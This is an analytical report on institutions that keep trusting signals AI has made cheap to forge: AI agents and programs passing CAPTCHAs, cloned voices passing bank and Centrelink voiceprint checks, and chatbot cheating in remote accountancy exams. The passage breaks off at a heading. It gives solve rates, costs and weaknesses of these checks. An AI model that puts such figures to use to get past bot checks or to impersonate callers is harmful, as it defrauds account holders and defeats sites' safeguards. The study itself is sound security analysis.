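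*Robot Visions* (Sivakorn and Gottlieb, 2026) recounts a 2016 test in which a program solved 70.8 percent of Google's picture puzzles. Sivakorn was one of the researchers behind the test. *Breaking reCAPTCHAv2* (Plesner, Vontobel and Wattenhofer, 2024), from ETH Zurich, reported a rate of 100 percent.

The 2016 rate is for single puzzles, while the 2024 rate is for sessions. A session is one visit to the checkpoint, during which Google can set several puzzles before letting the visitor through, and a wrong answer usually just brings another puzzle. The Zurich team's model classified only 82 percent of individual pictures correctly, but that was enough to pass every session in its main tests. In the most favourable conditions, the program needed an average of 2.71 puzzles per session, while the only human participant, working in the same set-up, needed 3.50. The difference could be chance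 (p = 0.11).

In one early series, the program passed 20 sessions easily, but Google's system then stopped it by continuing to present puzzles until the researchers gave up after about 200.

In *Robot Visions*, Sivakorn and Gottlieb's program got through 463 of 500 sessions (92.6 percent) on demonstration pages and real login pages. The Zurich team had a higher rate in 2024, but it had trained a model on about 14,000 labelled pictures. Sivakorn and Gottlieb's task was harder because they used free, general-purpose models without extra training, on an ordinary laptop. Half of the successful sessions took less than a minute.

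Searles and colleagues had 1,400 people solve 14,000 CAPTCHAs and compared their results with the best published results for bots.

| Puzzle | People: correct | People: seconds | Software: correct | Software: seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distorted text | 50–84% | 9–15 | 99.8% | under 1 |
| Google's picture puzzles | 81% | 15–26 | 85% | 17.5 |
| Picture puzzles from hCaptcha, a rival service | 71–81% | 18–32 | 98% | 14.9 |

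The comparison is rough because the software figures come from other papers that used different puzzles. For distorted text, the researchers also had no answer key, so they measured how often people who saw the same text gave the same answer. Ignoring capitalization raises average agreement from 65 to 85 percent.

Even so, the table undermines the original premise. If half the visitors shown one of Google's picture puzzles were bots and everyone got one try, these success rates would mean that people made up about 49 percent of those who passed. A correct answer would therefore be no evidence that a visitor was human.

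### Puzzles that still stop AI agents

AI has done much worse on other kinds of puzzle. *Open CaptchaWorld* (Luo, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested AI agents (language models that operate a web browser) on 20 types of puzzle, with actions such as sliding a piece into place or clicking icons in a given order. The best agent, which ran on OpenAI's o3 model, solved 40 percent, while people solved 93.3 percent. If half the visitors were bots like that one, people would make up 70 percent of those who passed, so passing was still a signal that a visitor was human.

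This is consistent with the results for Google's puzzles, because Luo and colleagues left out distorted text and simple picture sorting, which they say basic programs can already solve. The 40 percent rate is imprecise. Each agent was given each type of puzzle once, so the rate seems to represent 8 puzzles out of 20.

Agents have improved since, though unevenly. *CaptchaAgent* (2026) describes an agent built for such puzzles. Using a Google model from 2025, it solved 46.8 percent of the same collection. In *CAPTCHA Solving for Native GUI Agents* (2026), special training raised one model's success rate from 39 to 84 percent on a different set of puzzles. Among general-purpose models, GPT-5.4 scored 57 percent on that set and Gemini 3 Flash scored 60 percent.

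*HLL*, a benchmark published by Song, Su and colleagues in June 2026, examined what makes agents fail. It tested eight models on ten types of puzzle, then added distracting material to the page, made some puzzles harder, or checked how the agent had reached its answer. In the last condition, a correct answer counted only if the agent's clicks and drags fitted the way the puzzle is meant to work. The table shows average success rates for three of the models.

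| Condition | Claude Opus 4.6 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain page | 90% | 74% | 70% |
| Cluttered page | 79% | 66% | 70% |
| Harder puzzles (five types) | 62% | 24% | 37% |
| Solving process also checked (eight types) | 24% | 45% | 26% |

Checking the process made the largest difference for Claude Opus 4.6, which scored 88 percent on the same eight types when only the answer counted. The way a visitor solves a puzzle may therefore be a better signal than the answer, much as typing rhythm worked better than attention checks for testing survey respondents. But the process checks used the benchmark's own rules, and a commercial service's checks may be easier or harder to pass. Companies have also released stronger models since the test.

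Two cases reported in September 2026 show that results can vary widely even among the newest models. *AI agents hate CAPTCHA, too* (Capelouto, 2026) and *Are AIs Still Struggling with CAPTCHAs?* (Schneier, 2026) describe a case disclosed by Anthropic, in which one of its most powerful Claude models had to find the shape that didn't match the others and went over the same pictures so many times that the puzzle expired. That same week, an OpenAI employee showed GPT-6 Astra passing all 48 levels of a "not a robot" test, according to *Astra 非机器人验证 48 关全通，再见 reCAPTCHA！* (郑, 2026). Each is a single case that somebody chose to publish, so neither gives a success rate.

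A CAPTCHA that stops a program today may not stop it for long. *Training AIs to Solve CAPTCHAs* (Schneier, 2026) reproduces the abstract of a study whose program solved 85 percent of puzzles across 16 categories. The researchers also simulated a year in which the CAPTCHA's operator changed its pictures every month to defeat the program, and the program recovered every time.

### What repeated tries do to a solving rate

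On most tests of single puzzles, AI still fails often enough to look harmless. But a bot that fails can usually try again. If it has a chance p of solving each puzzle, its chance of solving at least one in n tries is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

Sivakorn and Gottlieb's program solved 43.5 percent of puzzles in which a single photograph is cut into 16 squares. By the formula, its chance of solving at least one in five tries is about 94 percent. It solved 58 percent of puzzles made up of nine separate pictures, which raises the five-try chance to nearly 99 percent.

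The formula assumes that one correct answer is enough and that each try is independent of the last, and neither is quite true. Google can demand several correct answers, and the program failed at particular objects, solving none of the 24 photographs of pedestrian crossings. If each session stuck to one kind of object, the same data would give a success rate of about 86 percent in five tries instead of 94. The independence assumption matters even more for Open CaptchaWorld. An agent that always solves 8 types of puzzle and never solves the other 12 scores 40 percent, but it will never get past a site that uses one of those 12, however many times it tries.

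The live sessions are better evidence than the formula. With up to 20 tries per session, the program passed 88 percent of sessions with only single-photograph puzzles and more than 99 percent of those with only separate pictures. Lenient marking probably helped. In Sivakorn and Gottlieb's own test, an answer was wrong if it missed one square, while Google seems to accept some answers that a reasonable person might give, such as including the rider in a search for motorcycles.

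It isn't clear why the other 37 sessions failed. Sivakorn and Gottlieb say they failed because Google still suspected the visitor, not because the answers were wrong. Yet they also show that failures were concentrated in sessions with the puzzles their program was worst at. Both could be true if Google gives visitors it suspects more of the harder puzzles.

A success rate for individual puzzles can also overstate the risk. Sivakorn and Gottlieb gave the same puzzles to Claude Sonnet 5, an AI assistant they directed in plain English rather than code. It solved 95.5 percent of the puzzles made of separate pictures and 50.5 percent of those made from a single photograph, beating the free models on both. But it took an average of 38 seconds on the separate pictures and 84 on the single photographs, and a session expires after about two minutes. In a small number of live trials, it chose the right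 squares but often ran out of time, so Sivakorn and Gottlieb gave no success rate for it.

### How many sites still use puzzles

Several counts show that CAPTCHAs remain common, but they disagree about how common.

| Source and date | Sites covered | Share using a CAPTCHA |
|---|---|---|
| Searles and colleagues, 2023 | 200 most popular | 34% (reCAPTCHA alone) |
| BuiltWith, in the same paper | 673 million | 2.3% |
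| Teoh and colleagues, 2025 | Million most popular | over 25% |
| Zyte, 2026 | Its own sample | 22.5% |
| *Captcha Services*, 2026 | All websites in its survey | 14.6% |

BuiltWith tracks the technology websites use, and Zyte sells tools for collecting data from websites. Sivakorn and Gottlieb cite the count by Teoh and colleagues. The differences probably come mostly from which sites were counted, since popular sites are more likely to need protection. The table therefore can't show whether use is rising or falling.

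Most of these counts also don't distinguish puzzles from other kinds of CAPTCHA. Teoh and colleagues do, and found visual puzzles on 94 percent of the sites with CAPTCHAs. But reCAPTCHA, which has a 67.5 percent market share according to *Captcha Services*, comes in versions with and without puzzles, so a site that switched between them would stay in the count. Cloudflare Turnstile, which doesn't use picture puzzles, made up 39.4 percent of the CAPTCHAs that Zyte detected.

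Even a site with a puzzle may rarely show it. The version of reCAPTCHA that Searles and colleagues tested first asks visitors to tick a box, and it let 71 to 85 percent of participants through without a picture puzzle, depending on the difficulty setting. The newest version sets no puzzles itself. It scores each visitor's behaviour from 0 (very suspicious) to 1 (very likely human), and each site decides what score is good enough.

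When Plesner and colleagues gave their program a real person's browsing history and cookies (small files that websites use to recognise returning visitors), the average number of puzzles per session fell from 8.4 to 2.7. Google had apparently already shifted much of its trust from puzzle answers to visitors' browsing records.

### The puzzle as a price on abuse

Site owners could also say that they always used CAPTCHAs to make abuse more expensive and never expected a puzzle to prove anything. Long before AI could solve picture puzzles, bot operators could send them to services that paid workers to solve them. Searles and colleagues mention a large study from more than a decade earlier that recruited participants through one of these services. A correct answer showed that a person had looked at the puzzle, but that person might have been working for a spammer. On this view, a site can rationally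 keep a CAPTCHA as long as it deters enough abusers.

This is a good defence of the puzzles of 2015, but it gets weaker as solving gets cheaper. In 2025, Teoh and colleagues' program used a paid AI service, at 2.4 cents per puzzle, and solved 60.7 percent of puzzles across 26 types, so each correct answer cost about 4 cents. A spammer who earns a tenth of a cent per message would lose money at that price, but someone who resells concert tickets could still profit. Sivakorn and Gottlieb's program took time to run but cost almost no money. At the speeds they report, one laptop could get through about 800 sessions a day if Google never blocked it.

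How much abuse a puzzle prevents also depends on how many bots can solve it. Suppose 1,000 bots reach a puzzle. If all of them were as good as Sivakorn and Gottlieb's program, it would stop 74. If only one in ten were that good and the rest couldn't solve it at all, it would stop about 907. An attack test measures what a capable attacker can do, but most spammers may not have developed that ability. Similarly, Westwood's test of an AI survey respondent measured what one could do, while later estimates addressed how often such respondents turn up.

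Behavioural scoring makes the puzzle less important, but visitors with low scores usually get a puzzle as a second chance. If a correct answer cancels the low score, a bot that is good at puzzles can still get in after the scoring has caught it. Sivakorn and Gottlieb call this fallback the weakest link in the defence. However, Plesner and colleagues point out that some people don't have a convincing browsing history and could lose access to services they need if there were no fallback.

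### What puzzles cost the people who solve them

A site that keeps a weak puzzle to make abuse harder also takes up its real users' time. If 1,000 people each spend 20 seconds on one of Google's picture puzzles, they lose about five and a half hours in total. That may be worth it to stop 907 bots, but it is hard to justify if the puzzle stops only 74.

CAPTCHAs are harder for some people than for others. Searles and colleagues found that solving times rose by an average of 0.09 seconds for each year of age, so a 70-year-old would take about 4.5 seconds longer than a 20-year-old. Blind people can't do picture puzzles and depend on audio versions. Plesner and colleagues cite an early study in which software could solve audio puzzles up to 71 percent of the time. They report that Google therefore limits how many audio puzzles one user can solve. This limit also restricts blind people, who have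 no alternative.

Puzzles may drive people away too. In a follow-up study by Searles and colleagues, 174 of 574 participants (30 percent) gave up before the end. People who met the puzzles while creating accounts were more than twice as likely to quit as people who had signed up only to solve CAPTCHAs. Participants faced ten puzzles for a small payment, so a shopper who meets one puzzle at the checkout is probably much less likely to quit. Still, a shop is more likely to notice spam than to find out why a customer left, so it may overestimate how well its CAPTCHA is working.

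### What a site owner believes

The length of the lag depends on what a correct answer is supposed to show. If it should show that the visitor is a genuine user, the lag has lasted at least 16 years and AI didn't start it, because anyone could buy a false signal by 2010, when researchers published the study that used a solving service. If it should show only that a person looked at the puzzle, forging it probably became cheap between 2024, when the Zurich team released its code, and September 2026, when free models could solve the puzzles without training, so the lag is under three years so far.

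If site owners never treated the answer as proof of either, there is no lag. A solving rate can't show whether they did, because it only measures how often the puzzle is solved. One owner may think the puzzle keeps bots out, another may want a cheap obstacle, and a third may not have thought about it since installing it years ago. All three sites would look the same to a visitor and appear in the usage counts. Zyte describes every CAPTCHA as a deliberate security decision, but that shows at most that someone once chose to install it.

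What a site allows after a correct answer shows more about how much it trusts the CAPTCHA. A ticket seller that lets anyone who solves a puzzle buy 50 seats is treating the answer as proof that the buyer is human. A seller that limits every buyer to four seats and still checks for suspicious orders is probably using the puzzle only to slow bots down. Researchers could also send the latest AI solving rates to a random selection of sites and see whether those sites tightened their checks more often than the others. But an owner who changed nothing might not have read the message.

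## Case history: voice authentication since 2023

People who phone Centrelink, Australia's welfare service, can prove who they are by saying "In Australia, my voice identifies me". If the voice matches, they don't need a PIN or answers to security questions. Centrelink clearly trusts the voice a lot, whereas it is hard to tell how much most websites trust a solved CAPTCHA. A journalist got past the check with a cloned voice in March 2023, and Centrelink was still offering it in November 2026.

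### How a voiceprint works

Callers enrol by repeating a set phrase three times, according to Services Australia's *Create your voiceprint*, and staff confirm their identity by other means. Software turns the recordings into a voiceprint, which Australian Government Architecture's *Services Australia voice biometric solution* describes as a mathematical model of the features that distinguish one voice from others. On later calls, the software scores how closely the caller's voice fits the model and accepts the caller if the score is above a threshold. Some systems need no set phrase. Fidelity, an American investment company, checks the caller's voice during the first few moments of ordinary conversation.

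Institutions liked voiceprints because they shortened calls and customers couldn't forget them. Fortune's *Meet your new password* (2013) reported that Barclays and Vanguard were already using them with some customers, in place of questions about account numbers and mothers' maiden names. Voiceprints also seemed to reduce fraud. HSBC UK (2021) estimated that its system, which had 2.8 million active users, had stopped almost £249 million of attempted fraud in a year, but that was before voice cloning was cheap.

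### Two journalists and their own accounts

In February 2023, the journalist Joseph Cox used an AI copy of his voice to get into his own bank account by phone. He made the copy with software from the voice-cloning company ElevenLabs, according to Biometric Update's *Journalist uses AI voice to break into own bank account*. *Fooling a Voice Authentication System with an AI-Generated Voice* (Schneier, 2023) identifies the bank as Lloyds.

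A Guardian Australia journalist did the same at Centrelink the next month. A voice clone made from four minutes of audio, together with a customer reference number, was enough to open the journalist's self-service account. Slashdot's *AI Fools Voice Recognition Used To Verify Identity By Australian Tax Office* quotes the Guardian as saying that millions of Australians used voiceprints to access their government records.

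Centrelink's records were easier to reach than some others because its self-service line was automated and accepted a voiceprint in place of a password. The Australian Taxation Office (ATO) and at least one bank used voiceprints during conversations with staff, according to the Guardian's report, as copied on the security news site CISO2CISO. A forger would have had to answer the staff's questions convincingly in real time, which was harder in 2023 than it is now.

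Services Australia, which runs Centrelink, defended its system. Spokesman Hank Jongen called voice recognition a "highly secure authentication method" and said staff applied extra tests when they noticed something unusual, according to YourLifeChoices' *Major security threat in government voice recognition*.

The two journalists did this without a laboratory or much money, so by early 2023 at the latest it was cheap to forge a voice well enough to fool at least these two systems.

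### Three years of warnings

On 29 March 2024, OpenAI previewed a tool that could copy a voice from a 15-second sample, PYMNTS reported. OpenAI held back the general release and encouraged "phasing out voice-based authentication as a security measure" for bank accounts (quoted in Mitchell, 2024, *OpenAI Warns Businesses to Phase Out Voice-Based Authentication*). Companies that sell voice authentication objected, including ValidSoft, which called the idea misguided in *Security Implications of OpenAI's Voice Engine* (2024).

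Less than two months later, Bank of Ireland announced that it was introducing voiceprints, according to Biometric Update's *Bank of Ireland to introduce voice biometrics to authentication for phone interactions*. The bank was adopting the signal more than a year after the Lloyds test, rather than being slow to drop a system it already used. It was getting more than 11,000 calls a day and wanted to handle them faster. A bank can measure shorter calls almost at once, but it may not be able to tell a successful clone from a genuine call until the customer complains.

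Some institutions were still telling customers that nobody could copy a voiceprint. A British government *Voice Identification Privacy Notice*, updated in February 2025, said that a voiceprint is "unique and cannot be replicated or stolen", and that nobody else could therefore get into the account. This may be true of the stored mathematical model, but a thief who can imitate the customer's voice doesn't need to copy the model.

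In July 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told a Federal Reserve conference that some financial institutions apparently still accepted a voiceprint as authority to move a lot of money. *AI's voice mimicking software is so powerful that Sam Altman is terrified* (Lichtenberg, 2025) reports that he called this "a crazy thing to still be doing". Altman didn't name any of the institutions, but several large firms advertise the practice. *Businesses Want Cybersecurity to Protect Voice Recordings, per Survey* (PLANADVISER, 2026) lists TIAA, Transamerica, Fidelity, Schwab and Empower as users of voice-based tools. Hundreds of regulators and bank executives were in Altman's audience, so ignorance had become a poor explanation for the delay.

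In January 2026, the ATO was still inviting callers to enrol in voice authentication. Under the ATO's *Privacy notice* (2026), callers who decline must answer a series of questions on every call. At Services Australia, a voice match still replaces the PIN, according to a guide last updated on 9 November 2026, about 44 months after the Guardian's test.

Centrelink's trust lag is therefore at least 44 months, unless it has since made its system much harder to fool. That is far longer than employers on Freelancer.com took to start discounting cover letters. Services Australia says the system can detect when someone is impersonating a customer or playing a recording. But the agency also vouched for the system in 2023, just after a journalist had fooled it, so its assurance is weak evidence until somebody repeats the test.

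### Who has stopped

Few banks, if any, seem to have publicly dropped voice authentication because of cloning, though some may have done so quietly. The clearest exits are by suppliers. Amazon stopped accepting new customers for its Voice ID service on 20 May 2025 and scheduled support to end a year later. Google removed its Speaker ID product from its website in July 2025, according to *AWS & Google Have Left the Voice Biometrics Market, Microsoft Is Retreating* (Mitchell, 2025).

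Cloning seems to have been only part of the reason. Matt Smallman, a consultant quoted by Mitchell, says that both products lacked features that large banks needed, including detection of synthetic speech. As synthetic speech became harder to detect, the risk to the companies' reputations grew, which made it easier for them to leave. Another consultant blamed Amazon's lack of investment. Biometric Update's *Amazon to end support for voice biometrics, recommends Pindrop* reports that Amazon referred its customers to another supplier of voice authentication, so it had not given up on the method.

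Microsoft, by contrast, announced a new voice feature for its call-centre software in *Use voice biometrics to authenticate for increased security* (2026). Customers can use the feature with or without one-time passwords. Microsoft had bought the market's dominant supplier, Nuance, in 2022, but by August 2025 Smallman thought Nuance's product would probably fade away.

NIST, the US standards body, rejected voice authentication in its *Digital Identity Guidelines* (2025), published in the same month as Altman's speech. The guidelines state, "Biometric comparison based on voice SHALL NOT be used." They allow fingerprints and faces under certain conditions, one of which is that the user also has a physical device, such as a phone or security key, that separately proves their identity. They don't allow voice even with such a device.

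NIST's general reasons for limiting biometrics apply especially well to voices. A biometric isn't a secret, and people can often obtain someone else's online. A system's false match rate, which is how often it mistakes one person for another, doesn't account for deliberate impersonation. But NIST writes these guidelines for access to US government systems, so they don't bind private banks or Australian agencies. Temoshok, Choong and colleagues (2025) write in *NIST SP 800-63B-4* that the guidelines aren't meant to constrain standards outside this purpose.

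### Cloned voices against a verification model

*Vulnerabilities of Audio-Based Biometric Authentication Systems Against Deepfake Speech Synthesis* (Hong, Jiang and colleagues, January 2026) tested whether a speaker verification model would accept cloned voices. The team, from Hong Kong Polytechnic University and the Chinese online bank WeBank, cloned the voices of 50 Mandarin speakers with three freely available programs. The experiment found a very large difference between chance matches and impersonations.

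The model's threshold was set so that it would accept the wrong person only once in 10,000 attempts, the rate NIST requires of biometric systems. It accepted 43.1, 56.2 and 82.7 percent of the clones, depending on the program. NIST recommends that fewer than 7 percent of impersonation attacks succeed in testing.

A stricter threshold would help only up to a point. On the model's similarity scale, two recordings of the same person typically score between 0.6 and 0.8. Clones made by the most successful program averaged 0.68, so a threshold high enough to reject most of them would also reject many real customers.

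Hong and colleagues describe the model in their abstract as a commercial system, but they trained it themselves, using a standard design and a public collection of speech. Their results therefore don't show how often any particular bank's system would fail, since a bank's model may be better, or may perform worse on a bad phone line. The study does suggest that the journalists' success in 2023 wasn't just luck. It also helps to date when voices became easier to forge, because Hong and colleagues note that the attacks researchers studied around 2019 needed far more data and computing power.

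### Detectors and unfamiliar voices

Banks and their suppliers reply that they don't rely on the voice match alone, because separate software checks whether the voice is synthetic. In Schwab's *The Evolution of AI Fraud* (2026), Mike Uhlenkamp, the company's director of voice products, says that even if a caller sounds like the customer, "the technology knows it's not", but Schwab gives no error rates.

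Hong and colleagues also tested a detector of this kind. They measured its *equal error rate*, the error rate at the setting where the share of synthetic voices it lets through equals the share of real voices it wrongly flags.

| Test of the detector | Equal error rate |
|---|---|
| Clones from the programs used in training | 0.83% |
| The same, with the audio compressed | 0.84–0.94% |
| Synthetic speech in English | 3.5–4.6% |
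| Background noise, with no noise in training | 16.2% |
| Background noise, after training with noise | 2.6% |
| Eight speech programs it had not met before | 24.8% |

The detector worked well on compressed audio and fairly well on a new language, and extra training mostly solved the problem of noise. It had much more trouble with audio from unfamiliar programs, because it had learned to recognise flaws left by the programs in its training data, and newer programs leave different ones.

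The 24.8 percent figure comes from only 326 clips, so the true rate could be several points higher or lower. Many of the clips also came from programs shown only in developers' demonstrations, and developers tend to pick good examples. Even so, an error rate near that level would cause trouble for a bank. Suppose a bank gets 11,000 calls a day, as Bank of Ireland does, and 15 of them come from fraudsters with cloned voices. With an error rate of 0.83 percent, the detector would catch nearly all 15 and wrongly flag about 90 customers. At 24.8 percent, it would catch about 11 and wrongly flag about 2,700. The bank could flag fewer customers by raising the detector's threshold, but it would then miss more of the clones.

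A weak detector is still better than none. If its errors were independent of the verification model's, the two together would let through 11 to 21 percent of clones, compared with 43 to 83 percent for the model alone. The real share could be higher, because a very good clone will probably fool both. It could be lower at a company that updates its detector often, as Schwab says it does. Hong and colleagues think suppliers will struggle to keep up, since new kinds of speech program appear every month and retraining can take months or years.

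### Voice as one check among several

Banks have a better defence when a voice match is only one of several checks a caller must pass. A cloned voice is of little use to someone who also has to call from the customer's phone. Schwab says its system examines the device, the carrier and the network during a call. TIAA told PLANADVISER that trained staff also watch for unusual activity, and American Banker's *Banks tighten ID checks as AI deepfakes get better* describes a similar layered approach at Stearns Bank.

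This defence depends on what the other checks are. At Centrelink in 2023, the only other thing the Guardian's journalist needed was a customer reference number, which can turn up in discarded mail. Fidelity tells customers that they will "no longer have to enter PINs or passwords" once they have a voiceprint. An institution that replaces a PIN or password with a voiceprint hasn't added a layer of security, unless it also runs checks that customers don't see.

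Outsiders usually can't find out what security checks a bank uses. In a complaint about Halifax, a British bank that uses voice recognition, the Financial Ombudsman Service decided that the bank could reasonably refuse to discuss its security systems with customers. Publishing a list of checks would help fraudsters, but keeping it secret means outsiders can't tell a bank with excellent checks from a bank with none.

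Banks that have extra checks don't want to use them on every call. Gaelan Woolham, of the consultancy Capco, argues that requiring several kinds of proof by default could annoy customers, and that banks should ask for more only when a call seems suspicious. This keeps most calls short, but it relies on the bank noticing suspicious calls, which a good voice clone makes harder.

### What callers would have to do instead

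Dropping voiceprints could make fraud worse if callers went back to answering questions, because criminals can buy or guess the answers, or trick customers into revealing them. Mitchell describes such tricks as currently a bigger danger to customers than cloned voices that fool a bank's software. In March 2025, the Social Security Administration, which pays US state pensions, announced that asking identifying questions by phone was "no longer enough to prevent fraud". About 40 percent of its direct deposit fraud involved someone phoning to change bank details, according to its *Correcting the Record About Social Security Direct Deposit and Telephone Services* (2025).

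Verification questions also shut out real customers. The Banking Ombudsman's *Verification questions breached no duty or obligation to customer* (2026) describes an older, long-standing customer in New Zealand who failed her bank's questions in August 2025 and lost access to online banking. She said the experience made her feel like a scammer.

A one-time code sent to the customer's phone is harder to forge than a voice, but a fraudster can still persuade the customer to read it out. NIST warns of this weakness and notes that some people live where there is no mobile coverage. It prefers devices that prove their identity by cryptography. These leave the customer no code to read out, but they are harder to use on an ordinary phone call.

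An institution whose only alternative is a few questions may therefore be right to keep its voiceprints for now. But it could ask for a PIN as well, so this doesn't justify letting a voice match replace the PIN. Asking for both would bring back the longer calls and forgotten PINs that voiceprints were meant to prevent.

### How often it happens

Nobody has published a good estimate of how often criminals get into accounts with cloned voices. The two journalists showed that a break-in was possible, but they cloned their own voices and already had their own account details. A thief would need a recording of the victim's voice and the victim's account details. Other journalists may have tried and failed without reporting it, because a failed attempt is less newsworthy.

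The ABA Banking Journal (2026), an American trade publication, reports that synthetic voice attacks on financial institutions rose about twentyfold in 2024 and that about one in 750 banking calls was flagged as potentially fraudulent. Neither figure shows how many attacks succeeded. The twentyfold rise may have started from a very low base, and a flagged call may not involve AI.

Banks could provide a much better measure from their own records by comparing the fraud rate for calls in which a voiceprint let the caller in with the rate for calls in which the caller answered questions or entered a code. If voiceprint calls had the lowest rate even now, banks would have good evidence for keeping voiceprints. The comparison would need similar customers and transactions, and it would miss frauds that no one had reported yet.

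### A person who trusted a voice

The largest recent loss in this area involved a cloned voice but no voiceprint. In February 2026, the chairman of Fideuram, the private banking arm of Italy's Intesa Sanpaolo, received a WhatsApp message that seemed to come from Intesa's chief executive and asked for urgent help with an overseas transaction. A caller using a senior lawyer's cloned voice then confirmed the request. The chairman believed it and told the finance department to send the money, mostly to accounts in China and Hong Kong.

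The fraudsters stole €95 million, according to Reuters' *AI messaging scam costs Italy's top bank Intesa millions, sources say* (2026). About €53 million was later recovered and some €36 million was still missing, which leaves about €6 million unexplained. The figures come from two unnamed sources, and both banks declined to comment.

The person who took the call thought he recognised the lawyer's voice, and the message he had already received made the call more believable. No software compared the voice with a stored model, so Fideuram could have banned voiceprints years earlier and still lost the money. A detector on its customer phone line would not have helped either, because the call did not go through that line. Schwab's advice that customers who doubt a call should hang up and ring back on a number they already know would have been more useful here.

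## Case histories: remote exams and outside code contributions

Some institutions have stopped relying on signals that AI made easy to forge, though Centrelink still accepts a caller's voice as proof of identity. Since March 2026, the Association of Chartered Certified Accountants (ACCA), a British professional body with more than 500,000 students worldwide, has required nearly all of them to sit their exams in supervised halls instead of at home. A month earlier, the developers of curl, a program that transfers data over the internet, stopped paying for reports of security flaws because so many came from chatbots and were wrong.

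ACCA's pass rates have hardly moved since the change. At curl, the junk reports had mostly stopped by April, probably because AI tools had improved rather than because the payments had ended.

### Why ACCA brought its students back

ACCA began offering remote exams during the pandemic so that students could keep qualifying under lockdown. The exams were supervised online, and a pass was supposed to show that the student had answered the questions alone, just as it would in an exam hall. AI made such a pass easier to fake. Scottish Financial News' *ACCA abandons remote exams as AI cheating outpaces safeguards* mentions students photographing questions to feed into chatbots. ACCA's chief executive, Helen Brand, said that cheating methods were outpacing the safeguards and that the problem had reached a "tipping point", according to City AM's *Accountancy body reverts to in-person exams over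 AI cheating fears*.

ACCA's *FAQs on the limited availability of remote exams* tells students about security concerns "as technology evolves", but doesn't mention AI or say how many people had cheated. ACCA still offers remote exams in countries where it has no exam centre, so that students there can qualify, and argues that holding fewer remote exams will keep its checks effective. That makes sense if the checks depend on staff time, but it wouldn't stop a student from using a phone that the webcam can't see. Students who pass at home in those countries work towards the same qualification as everyone else, so employers have no obvious way to tell who took their exams at home.

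In autumn 2025, ACCA emailed everyone who had sat a remote exam in the previous 18 months to tell them about the change. From 4 November, it stopped selling remote places for its on-demand exams in countries with an exam centre, though students could still use places they had already bought until those expired. The exams with fixed sessions moved to centres in March 2026.

The lag was 39 months counting from ChatGPT's release, but about 29 months counting from autumn 2023, when ChatGPT became able to read a photographed question. Before then, a candidate would have had to type out a long accounting problem under a webcam, which would have been slow and conspicuous.

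Ending remote exams mainly burdened students who live far from a centre. PQ magazine's *ACCA withdrawal of remote invigilated exams makes the national newspapers!* (2025) reports complaints from students that Northern Ireland had one centre and Devon and Cornwall had none. One student faced a 280-mile round trip for each exam. Another, who is disabled, asked what provision ACCA would make. ACCA replied that it would support such students in its centres, but did not say they could sit exams at home.

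### What happened to the pass rates

If many remote students had been cheating, pass rates should have fallen when they moved into exam halls. The simple average pass rate for the same 11 exams was 47.4 percent in March 2025 and 47.2 percent in March 2026 (ACCA, 2025; ACCA, 2026). Four pass rates rose, five fell and two stayed the same. The largest change was in Audit and Assurance, which fell from 47 to 43 percent but was back at 47 percent in June (ACCA, 2026). The averages for June and September 2026 were 46.9 and 47.5 percent.

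This is weak evidence of how much cheating there was, because few students sat exams at home. ACCA (2025) reported that 2,550 of the 35,150 on-demand exams in its June 2025 results, or 7 percent, were remote. If the share was similar in the main exams, cheating would have had to raise remote students' pass rate by about 28 percentage points to raise the overall rate by 2 points. A smaller effect would be hard to distinguish from the ordinary variation between sittings. By contrast, every student changed format in the university course where failures jumped after a supervised exam replaced a take-home one.

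Some students who had relied on a chatbot may also have studied harder once they knew they couldn't use one. ACCA could get a much better answer from its own records by comparing the later results of students who used to sit exams at home with those of similar students who had always used a centre.

The extra travel did not visibly reduce the number of students. The table combines figures from ACCA (2025), PQ magazine's *ACCA option pass rates come good* (2025) and Umesh's *ACCA releases September 2026 exam results* (2026).

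| Sitting | Entrants, 2025 | Entrants, 2026 | Finished their last exam, 2025 | Finished their last exam, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March | 90,707 | 92,224 | 3,877 | 3,334 |
| June | 111,639 | 119,662 | 4,527 | 4,690 |
| September | 98,551 | 102,263 | 3,807 | 4,042 |

The number of students who finished fell 14 percent in the first sitting after the change, but rose in the next two. A few hundred people in places like Cornwall could still have given up or postponed without a noticeable effect on the worldwide totals.

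### The regulator and the actuaries

Britain's Financial Reporting Council (FRC), which supervises accountancy and actuarial bodies, was worried about exam cheating before ChatGPT existed. In July 2022, it asked the largest audit firms and the professional bodies for assurances about cheating, after regulators in several countries had punished firms for it (FRC, 2022). Kingsley Napley's *Accountancy regulators confront AI cheating in exams* (2026) gives the example of EY, which agreed in 2022 to pay a $100 million fine in the United States over cheating on ethics exams. The FRC published its *Exam cheating review* (2022) on 21 December, three weeks after ChatGPT's release. The FRC's requests gave ACCA reason to examine its exam security more than three years before it closed most remote exams, although the scandals that prompted them did not involve chatbots.

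The FRC pushed harder with the Institute and Faculty of Actuaries (IFoA), which had stopped supervising its exams altogether in 2020. FRC (2025) says the FRC stressed the importance of bringing supervision back, and that the IFoA did so for all exams in April 2025. The IFoA then noted a significant drop in suspected cheating. The FRC gives no numbers, and a new format can change how many cases staff notice as well as how many occur. IFoA (2024) had earlier put improper conduct at around 2 percent, which presumably excludes undetected cheating.

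The IFoA also kept a remote option. In August 2024, it announced plans to check candidates' identity and watch them by webcam at home. But the monitoring software had technical problems, and IFoA's *Important update on April 2025 exam session* says it was also difficult to install on secure company computers. IFoA's *Lifelong learning* describes a hurried move to mainly in-person exams and says the exams are now closed-book and closed-web, partly to reduce the misuse of AI. Even then, IFoA (2025) told candidates that there was still "a role for remote invigilation". According to IFoA's *Remote invigilation FAQs for April 2025 exam candidates*, candidates in 2026 could still state a preference for it, though most would sit in centres.

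The IFoA moved to exam centres mainly because of a software failure. It ended up close to ACCA's position without having decided that candidates could cheat under webcam supervision, so the date of the move would be a poor estimate of when it stopped trusting remote supervision.

Other bodies have kept some online exams too. Kingsley Napley reports that the Institute of Chartered Accountants in England and Wales still permits some, while acknowledging that very few high-stakes exams now rely on remote supervision. The Association of Taxation Technicians bans AI tools during its online exams and requires webcams.

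The FRC's *Report on its supervision of the professional bodies during 2025/26* (2026) acknowledges that remote exams and AI tools had raised the risk of misconduct. Yet it treats stable or improving pass rates as a sign that changes to the syllabus hadn't weakened the exams. Pass rates alone can't show that, because cheating would also raise them.

### What a detailed bug report used to show

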